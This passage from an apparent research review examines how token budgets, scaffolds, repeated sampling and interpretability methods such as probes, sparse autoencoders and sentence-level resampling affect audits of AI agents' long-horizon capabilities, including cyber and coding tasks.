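where c is a constant. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI adds that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions and a week's work billions. Those round numbers rise faster than the formula allows. If a one-minute task costs 10,000 tokens, even an exponent of 1 gives only 24 million for a 40-hour week. One of AISI's simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens, which is much closer to the formula than to billions.

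The minimum also tends to be too high for the hardest tasks, because agents rarely solve them and there are fewer successful runs to take it from. This may explain some of the slope, but probably not most of it, since a longer program or attack does require more work.

If long tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens a model's measured time horizon. AISI's estimate of the 80 per cent cyber horizon for one model at the current frontier rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. For another recent model, it rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The gap between the two models grows from 80 minutes to 10 hours, although their horizons grow by similar factors (seven and six). A larger budget also makes progress look faster. The trend for models from the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than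 at 2.5 million.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight or more, so 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It keeps the low cap of 2.5 million tokens for its trend because this keeps models comparable and because the newest models solve nearly everything in the suite without the cap.

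Larger token budgets may not improve results on every kind of work. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon on software tasks. The model may have been too weak to use the extra tokens, or 8 million may already have been enough for METR's tasks.

### Separating the scaffold from the budget

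AISI's curves mostly isolate the effect of the budget, because the scaffold stays the same along each curve. Measuring the scaffold's effect requires the opposite experiment, with different scaffolds and equal spending. Early estimates usually mixed the two. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of "post-training enhancement": tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain,

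$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to do equally well. Most gains were above 5 and some were above 20.

Many of these gains also required more inference compute. On many benchmarks, chain-of-thought prompting improved performance as much as more than 9 times the training compute would have, but it used about 10 times as much compute for inference. On a mathematics benchmark, generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a trained verifier rated highest was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute, and used 200 times the inference compute. But even in 2023, tools could add ability without extra inference compute, as they did for Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine. Its gain was equivalent to more than 20 times the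 training compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

The clearest recent example of a scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 with the standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long histories, it scored 99.9 per cent for $19,000. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that a similar change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens. A bigger budget can't explain these gains, because Astra's cost and Sol's token use both fell. The models could reuse work that the standard scaffold had discarded.

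METR found no such advantage for specialised coding scaffolds. It gave Opus 4.5 the same token budget in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, as in ReAct, and did the same for GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Yet *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-Bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5 of 45.9 per cent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code. Claude Code's advantage evidently depends on the tasks and on the scaffold it is compared with.

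*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs stopped by a software fault, and the difference falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on these tasks than Anthropic's smaller models did. The comparison isn't clean, because the ReAct scaffold used a different web tool from the other two and all models ran with their reasoning mode off.

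Random variation can also look like a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by up to 0.267, or 4 tasks out of 15, but the noise in a single trial was about half as large. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, with each of two scaffolds. The outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, and the model solved 38 in at least one of the two runs. The scaffolds led to different strategies, but two runs with the same scaffold would probably have differed on some tasks as well.

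Scaffolds also change how far a budget goes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40 between scaffolds, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. These scaffolds look nearly equal with generous budgets, but under a tight cap the less efficient ones would run out of tokens first, making the model seem less capable. A model also needs a suitable scaffold to use a large budget, since long runs require compaction or stored notes. AISI acknowledges that it can't say precisely how much of the improvement it measured on cyber tasks came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

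### Where more spending doesn't help

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model writing medical advice has no comparable way to test its answer. McFadyen and colleagues add that their scaffold or the automatic grader may have hidden some improvement.

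AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite, even though their average scores rose. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model will solve every task an older one solved.

With a larger budget, a model sometimes just does more work on a poor idea. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents that train other models. It found that about 14 million additional tokens led to only one more solved problem on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, which could easily be chance. The agents refined the strategy they had started with instead of finding a better one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a harder test from the research group Epoch AI, in which frontier models had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Their best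 attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models clearly lacked more than money, but the test had only one target, so it doesn't show that no budget would be enough.

A more elaborate scaffold can lower a score by changing the question. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task among several calls and then combines their answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. It often dropped the answer options of multiple-choice questions before passing them on, so the model answered an open-ended question instead. The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each changed the average by less than one point. On questions that test whether a model tells users what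 they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The study measured safety, not capability, but a scaffold could also drop part of a question in a capability test.

### New computation or repeated sampling

A higher score at a larger budget can mean that the agent did work no short attempt could do, or that it had more chances to do what it already did occasionally. Liu and colleagues compared agents with a baseline that only resamples. Suppose one person makes n independent attempts at a task, another makes m, and each keeps the best. All n + m attempts are equally likely to be the best overall, so the first person wins with probability

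$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

On the Elo scale, which turns winning chances into chess ratings, this is a difference of $400 \log_{10}(n/m)$ points. Resampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, whatever the task. An agent that gains faster must be building usefully on its earlier work.

Researchers tested four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes and speeding up GPU programs, with up to 100 million tokens per session. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. With results pooled across problems, all of them gained less at the largest budgets, so starting a new session would have helped more than continuing. On one packing problem, starting over became the better choice at about 38 million tokens. Three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones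 by 355. Human experts in programming contests didn't slow down like this, and for days they kept improving faster than repeated fresh starts would predict.

The equal-budget comparison by McFadyen and colleagues fits this pattern. Ten short attempts overtook one long attempt only at budgets of 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. At smaller budgets, each of the ten attempts was too short to get far. Ten attempts were better from about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and about 23,000 on HealthBench. Newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one, though that comparison used only 12 problems.

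Even a single long attempt can contain repeated guessing. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. With feedback, a model can rule out a wrong answer and try another, which is closer to sampling than to a long chain of new work. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

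For short programs, resampling can replace much of the written reasoning. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared a reasoning model with a version of the same size that doesn't reason at length. When tests picked the best of eight attempts by the version without long reasoning, it scored within 1.3 percentage points of a single attempt by the reasoning model on two benchmarks and 1.3 points higher on a third.

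Choosing badly can waste a correct solution. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the success rate as

$$P(\text{success}) = P(O) \cdot P(\text{success} \mid O)$$

where O means that at least one candidate is correct. On programming tasks, letting a model write three programs and then judge them scored 8.6 percentage points below a single attempt. Much of this loss came from cases where the judge returned no usable choice. Simply submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points, with no extra spending. What looked like harm from a larger budget was partly a fault in the scaffold.

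The best use of a large inference budget often combines cooperation between agents with independent attempts. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of organizing 100 agents on long tasks such as formal proofs and exploit development. Ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on all but two of the 12 tasks. The researchers compared them with a single team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten smaller teams did better on each. Working together improved the average result, and running several teams gave more chances of an unusually good one.

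No study gives a single percentage for how much of the gain comes from new computation. On expert questions, much of the gain seems to come from repeated sampling. On long software and mathematics tasks, continuing a single attempt works better than restarting until the attempt has used millions of tokens. An auditor could find solutions that depend on repeated sampling by running the same short attempt more often and examining the successes. That won't work for The Last Ones, because a model that stops after 2 million tokens never reaches the final steps of the attack.

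## What the features of one pass reveal about multi-step ability

The best case for single-pass audits is that every step of a long attack uses the same weights, including the steps that a short attempt never reaches. Apart from what tools compute, a trajectory consists entirely of forward passes, and adding tokens to the context doesn't change the weights. If an agent spots a flaw in a program at its nine-hundredth step, each pass that contributed used a skill that was in the weights from the start. An auditor who could list all these skills would know what any trajectory has to be built from.

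This argument is right about the weights. It is also useful to auditors, who can write a plausible context themselves and test a late step without waiting for the model to reach it. But to predict performance on long tasks from a list of skills, auditors need tools that identify the skills correctly and a measure of how well the skills work together.

### Reasoning skills in base models

A base model has had only its initial training on large amounts of text. Developers can turn it into a reasoning model with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards solutions that reach the right answer, or with distillation, which trains it to imitate a stronger model's solutions. If the component skills come from the initial training, auditors should be able to find signs of them in the base model.

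In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found one such sign in Llama 3.1 8B. They had the base model, a chat version and a distilled reasoning version solve school arithmetic problems in numbered steps, then trained probes to identify the step number from the activation just before each step. The probes identified step 1 with more than 99 per cent accuracy at every layer of all three models. For step 5, accuracy started at 58 to 77 per cent and passed 90 per cent only after layer 6. Probes trained on one version mostly worked on the others, so the later training had not created this structure.

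An auditor can know how far a model has got in a solution without knowing whether the solution is any good. Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on the chat version's activations to predict whether its final answer would be right. They scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers averaged about 0.63 with activations from the first few steps and reached 0.87 with activations from the end of the solution. An auditor reading the early passes would have learned little about whether the model would succeed. The late classifier transferred badly, falling to 0.73 on competition mathematics and 0.64 on MMLU.

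A more direct test is to make a base model reason by switching on skills it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues did this for nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They trained SAEs with only 5 to 15 features on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning model's solutions. Each feature stood for a kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. For each feature, they then found a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.

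In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activation to select which direction to add. The measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

On MATH-500, for example, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored 61.1 per cent, its RL-trained counterpart scored 95.8 per cent, and the hybrid scored 81.8 per cent, recovering 60 per cent of the gap. Across four pairs of base and RL-trained models and three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76 per cent of the gap while steering only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Steering with random directions made the base model worse, so the learned directions mattered.

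Recovery was much lower for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 per cent, but their detailed results match that figure only if a model trained with both distillation and RL is included. The four purely distilled pairs average 8.5 per cent. Recovery is probably lower because distillation teaches a model new skills, whereas RL mostly teaches it when to use skills it already has, although the steering method may simply work less well on distilled models.

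The component-skill argument holds up fairly well for RL-trained models. But the hybrid took the timing of its reasoning skills from the reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter base model solved 82 per cent of the problems with that timing and 61 per cent without it, so an auditor could have found all the base model's reasoning skills and still not known which score to expect.

### Recovering answers when the written solution fails

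Some evidence suggests that a single activation can hold nearly everything needed to solve a problem. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the same arithmetic problems under two prompts. One prompt asked for step-by-step working and the other for only the answer. They copied the activation at one token of the written working into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the working at about half the layers.

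Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent of the problems when it wrote out its working and 8.7 per cent when it did not. At least one copied activation led to the right answer on 99.5 per cent of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that the model got wrong when it wrote out its working.

The words "at least one" matter because working of 150 tokens, copied at 16 layers, gives 2,400 attempts at a single problem. With that many attempts, a model could solve almost any problem at least once even if each activation contained little of the solution. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a later study with the same approach, found that on average only 17 per cent of the activations from this model recovered the answer.

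The copied activations also rarely supplied a finished answer. When a copied activation led Llama to write out a full solution, the result was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with only 10.8 per cent when Llama answered immediately. Activations from early in the working succeeded more often than later ones, even though little of the calculation had happened by then. The early activations lost this advantage when Llama could write fewer than 25 further tokens. The copied activations probably gave Llama an understanding of the problem and a tendency to work through it in writing, and Llama then did the arithmetic in new forward passes.

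The content of the activations mattered, because when Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful ones with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7 per cent still led to the right answer. So the activations contained the information needed to solve many problems the models got wrong. The researchers found this by running the models onwards from each activation, which is closer to elicitation than to reading features.

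### Skills that don't combine

A model can have every part of a skill and still be unable to combine them. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, such as where a person works and which city that company is in. The training data contained every fact, but it included two-step questions about only 90 per cent of the people and things. The researchers then tested the models on two-step questions about the remaining 10 per cent.

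Models trained to answer directly got none of these questions right, while models trained to write the intermediate fact first got them all right. An auditor could have confirmed that a direct-answer model had stored both facts needed for a question, but would have been wrong to infer that the model could answer it.

Writing out the reasoning didn't always help. In another task, the models had to find the one item that met two conditions. On new items, the models that wrote out their reasoning got the intermediate steps right 93 per cent of the time but the final answer right only 1 per cent of the time. These are small models trained on artificial data, and large models often do combine facts, as Claude did with Dallas and Austin. But an auditor still has to test separately whether a model knows the facts and whether it combines them.

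### Reliability over a hundred steps

Suppose a model has the right skills and combines them correctly. A long task then depends on how often it makes a mistake. As with the digits in long multiplication, the chance of completing n independent steps is pⁿ if each succeeds with probability p and nothing corrects an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

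$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 690 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,900 |

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will usually fail a hundred-step task, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will usually finish it. This difference would be very hard to see in their features, because both models could have the same features active on almost every step, and a probe that is itself wrong 3 per cent of the time is too inaccurate to tell them apart. Distinguishing them by their behaviour would take something like a thousand trials of the same step, because the less reliable model has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred separate trials without a mistake.

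In practice, the reliability of a step also changes during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its reliability were constant, that would mean about 95 per cent accuracy per turn, well below its accuracy on the first.

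Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors. When the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, became less accurate at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem. An auditor who examined only the first turn would have found a nearly perfect skill in all these cases and couldn't have told which models would sustain it.

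It is less clear how the risk of failure changes over a realistic task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time would then be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

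Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths can't settle this. If some tasks are easy and some hard, each with its own constant risk of failure, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones as length increases. Its remaining successes are mostly on easy tasks, so the average risk appears to fall although no task became safer. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five frontier models in METR's data, Zhao's estimates suggest that the risk rises within a task, unless human working time is a poor guide to difficulty. The 37 per cent in the table therefore illustrates how errors accumulate and shouldn't be used as a forecast for a real agent.

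### What error correction changes

Most useful tasks allow some mistakes, provided that something catches them. If the agent or its scaffold repairs a share r of all errors before they do any damage, the effective reliability of a step becomes

$$p' = 1 - (1-p)(1-r)$$

When p is 99 per cent, repairing half the errors raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 61 per cent. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90 per cent, which is also the chance for a model that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

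A scaffold can also prevent errors by asking for the same step several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the samples are independent and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, accepting an answer only once it leads by two votes raises reliability to about 99.99 per cent per step, or about 99 per cent over a hundred steps. Over a million steps, a run with a lead of two would almost certainly fail, but a lead of four would again give about 99 per cent.

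Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly, using a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length. A short program could solve the puzzle with much less computation, and they chose it only for its length. The scaffold also divided the task into single moves, and a software project would be far harder to divide into such small steps. Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes every time. But the voting happens outside the weights, so an auditor would find the same features in the model whether it failed within a few hundred moves without voting or completed a million with it.

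Agents are often bad at correcting themselves. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 per cent of runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on the contradiction. These figures exaggerate the problem because the sample excludes runs in which an agent fixed its mistake and succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that catching the first error matters more than making errors rarer. The formula for p′ implies that cutting the error rate helps as much as cutting the share of errors that go unrepaired by the same proportion, so which matters more depends on which is easier to cut.

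To estimate r, an auditor has to run the agent with the feedback it would get in use.

### Testing features labelled as reasoning

Researchers usually look for features for error correction, or for reasoning in general, by comparing activations on reasoning text with activations on ordinary text and keeping the features that differ most. Reasoning text also contains many distinctive words, such as "wait" and "let", so a feature found this way may respond to the words alone.

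Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They examined 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. In each configuration, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated it into ordinary web text. If the feature tracked reasoning, this should have had little effect on its activation.

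Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became noticeably more active, depending on the configuration, but that range includes weak effects. In the main results, the effect was large for 23 to 66 per cent of the features.

The remaining features needed a subtler test. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, based on the texts that activated it. To test whether the feature tracked something other than reasoning, the model wrote texts without reasoning that were meant to activate it, and reworded reasoning texts to stop it from activating without changing their meaning. The model had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

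They trace the problem to the sparsity penalty used to train SAEs. Suppose reasoning text always contains a verbal cue with strength 1 along one direction. The reasoning itself varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. A penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every strength, and sets anything smaller to zero, leaves the cue at 0.8 but removes about 95 of the 100 reasoning components. The SAE then represents the cue well but captures little of the reasoning, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions.

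The standard for a genuine feature was strict. For instance, a feature that tracks one style of algebra would fail if it stopped activating when Gemini reworded the algebra, although it might still be useful to an auditor. The results don't rule out that many features represent reasoning jointly, nor do they contradict the steering experiments by Venhoff and colleagues, who optimised directions for their effect on the base model's output and checked that random directions didn't work. But auditors shouldn't count a feature labelled "self-correction" as evidence that the model corrects itself until someone has tested the label in a similar way.

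### When an answer becomes readable

Auditors could learn much more from the skills in a single pass if models worked out their answers before they started writing. Whether they do depends on the question. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied small arithmetic puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each variable at each token position and layer, and recorded where a probe could first read the variable's value with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

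Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probe got B right 50.5 per cent of the time and A only 17.9 per cent, not much better than guessing a digit. During the chain, probe accuracy reached 100 per cent for both, and eight other models showed the same pattern. When a puzzle included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, probes could never read its value reliably. These models seem to have done each calculation when they needed it, which fits the sharp drops in accuracy when researchers erase the chain.

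The models might still have been able to do the sums earlier, but they didn't need to because their prompts contained worked examples with every calculation written out.

On questions that mainly test recall, the answer can be present in a model's activations much sooner. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on reasoning models answering MMLU questions and could often read the final answer well before the chain of thought ended. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term, although the probe already assigned a very high probability to one answer at the first step. On other questions, the probe assigned a high probability to an answer only as the written reasoning progressed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looked for answers to yes-or-no questions at the last token before the chain begins. Its probe is the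 difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no", and steering along such directions can change the model's later answer.

For a question of this kind, an audit of the first pass may capture most of what the model can do. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cites work on multi-step calculations in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end. An auditor could use probes to sort tasks into these two kinds, but would first have to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of each task.

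### Readable information that a model doesn't use

Audits can also overestimate a model, because a probe may find information that plays no part in the model's output. When Llama 3.2 3B got puzzles wrong, Kudo and colleagues often found that the probe could read the correct value a few tokens before the model wrote a different one. An auditor relying on the probe alone would have recorded those puzzles as solved.

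They also found that altering activations in the written chain could change the final answer, while altering those in the original question did not. So even in the roughly half of cases where a probe could read B from the question, the model apparently used the value it wrote down later.

A model's activations can also contain evidence of an error that the model fails to correct when prompted to add another step. The late classifier built by Sun and colleagues correctly flagged 90 wrong solutions just before the model gave its answer. Prompting the model to add another step corrected only 26 of them, and it made 14 other solutions wrong that had been correct but were flagged by mistake.

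Interventions, such as replacing the Texas features with California ones in the Dallas example, are the best way to avoid this kind of overestimate, because they test whether the model uses the information that a probe can read.

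## How resampling shows which reasoning steps matter

Auditors can intervene on a model's written reasoning as well as on its activations. In resampling, they keep the text up to some point, have the model rewrite the rest many times, and compare the answers it reaches with and without a particular sentence. This shows which of the hundreds of steps in a long solution made the outcome more or less likely.

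### One trace is only one draw

A model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, because sampling is random and each token depends on the ones before it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that researchers should study the distribution of trajectories a prompt can lead to, since a single trace can't show what caused the outcome.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled text at individual tokens. They found many "forking tokens", including some punctuation marks, where choosing a different token leads to a very different outcome.

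Tokens are also discrete, so a researcher can't change one slightly and watch the answer shift, and gradients don't pass through the sampling step. But later passes depend only on the text so far, so anyone can restart the computation from any point by supplying that text. In slides about their paper, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) say the chain of thought plays a role in a reasoning model like the one activations play in a forward pass, with sentences as the intermediate states.

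### An example with five sentences

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. The answer is 60, but a model that counts the multiples of 10 twice gets 70. The table shows a correct solution sentence by sentence, with invented success rates. Each rate is the share of 100 continuations that reach 60 when the model starts from the solution up to and including that sentence. With no text to start from, the model succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

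| Sentence | Success rate (invented) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I need to count the numbers divisible by 2 or 5. | 41% | +1 |
| 2. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5. | 42% | +1 |
| 3. But multiples of 10 are in both lists, so I should count them only once. | 93% | +51 |
| 4. There are 10 of those. | 95% | +2 |
| 5. So the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. | 99% | +4 |

Sentence 3 accounts for the change. The other differences are too small to distinguish from chance with 100 continuations each. Sentences 4 and 5 contain the last calculation and the answer, but after sentence 3 the model would nearly always have reached that answer anyway.

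An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. After sentence 3, the model might still answer 70, because it hasn't subtracted anything yet. The older method would then identify sentence 4 or 5 as the important step, because that is when the model can first give the final answer. Resampling can identify an earlier sentence because it measures when the model becomes likely to reach that answer if it continues reasoning.

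The model's score of 40 per cent seems to understate its ability at this kind of problem, because it almost always finishes correctly once it has noticed the overlap. A prompt that reminds it to check for double counting would probably raise its score a lot.

### Planning and backtracking sentences

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They split these into sentences, about 144 per solution. For each sentence, they had the model continue the solution 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that the model had to write something in its place.

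They measure the difference between the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

There is a complication, because a model that has to rewrite a sentence often writes the same thing again. In the example, suppose 30 of the 100 continuations that start before sentence 3 begin by noticing the overlap in other words, and 28 of these succeed. Only 14 of the other 70 succeed, which is 20 per cent. The fair comparison is between 20 and 93 per cent, not between 42 and 93. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only replacements with a different meaning:

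$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \;\|\; p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ its replacement, $A_{S_i}$ the answer when the model keeps the sentence and $A'_{S_i}$ the answer when it writes a replacement. If the only possible answers are 60 and 70, this filter raises the importance of sentence 3 from 0.89 to 1.64. The researchers turn each sentence into a vector with a small language model and count two sentences as different in meaning if their vectors' cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in their data.

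Planning sentences and sentences that express doubt or backtrack were the most important. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, but mattered less. Forced answering, however, gave calculations the highest score, which would be expected if they carry out a plan the model has already chosen. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by reasoning that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, and its chance of success fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success jumped. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs only 19 binary digits because the first 6 in 66666 is 110 in binary, not 0110. Forced answering did not reveal the importance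 of sentence 13 because the model still had to do all the arithmetic.

Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects a later one, by comparing how often the later sentence appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made a later decision to go through each step again 32 percentage points more likely.

### Attention between sentences

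Bogdan and colleagues compared these results with two measures from inside the network. The first uses attention heads, the parts of each layer that determine which earlier positions the layer draws on. For each head, they averaged the attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few sentences. Planning, doubting and self-checking sentences received the most attention from these heads.

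To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on a set of 32 problems fell from 64 to 28 per cent when the 512 were receiver heads, and to 37 per cent when they were mostly other heads from the same layers. The difference is statistically significant but modest, given that both tests removed over a quarter of the heads. A sentence's position in the solution also affects its receiver-head score, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

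The second measure, attention suppression, stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence and records how much their predicted probabilities change. It isolates direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. In the base-16 solution, it linked the decision to recheck "20 bits" to the discovery of the conflict with 19, and that discovery to the later explanation of the mistake. But sentences are never blocked in normal use, so the model may behave unusually when one is.

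Attention suppression and resampling give only weakly correlated results. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, but averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Nearby sentences tend to affect each other more, whatever they contain. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) therefore counts two sentences as dependent only if one's effect on the other is at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart.

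### Removing an idea that comes back

Deleting an idea can seem to have no effect because the model writes it again several sentences later. Redundancy can also hide a step's importance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting only one important step often revealed little, because the model could recover the answer from other steps.

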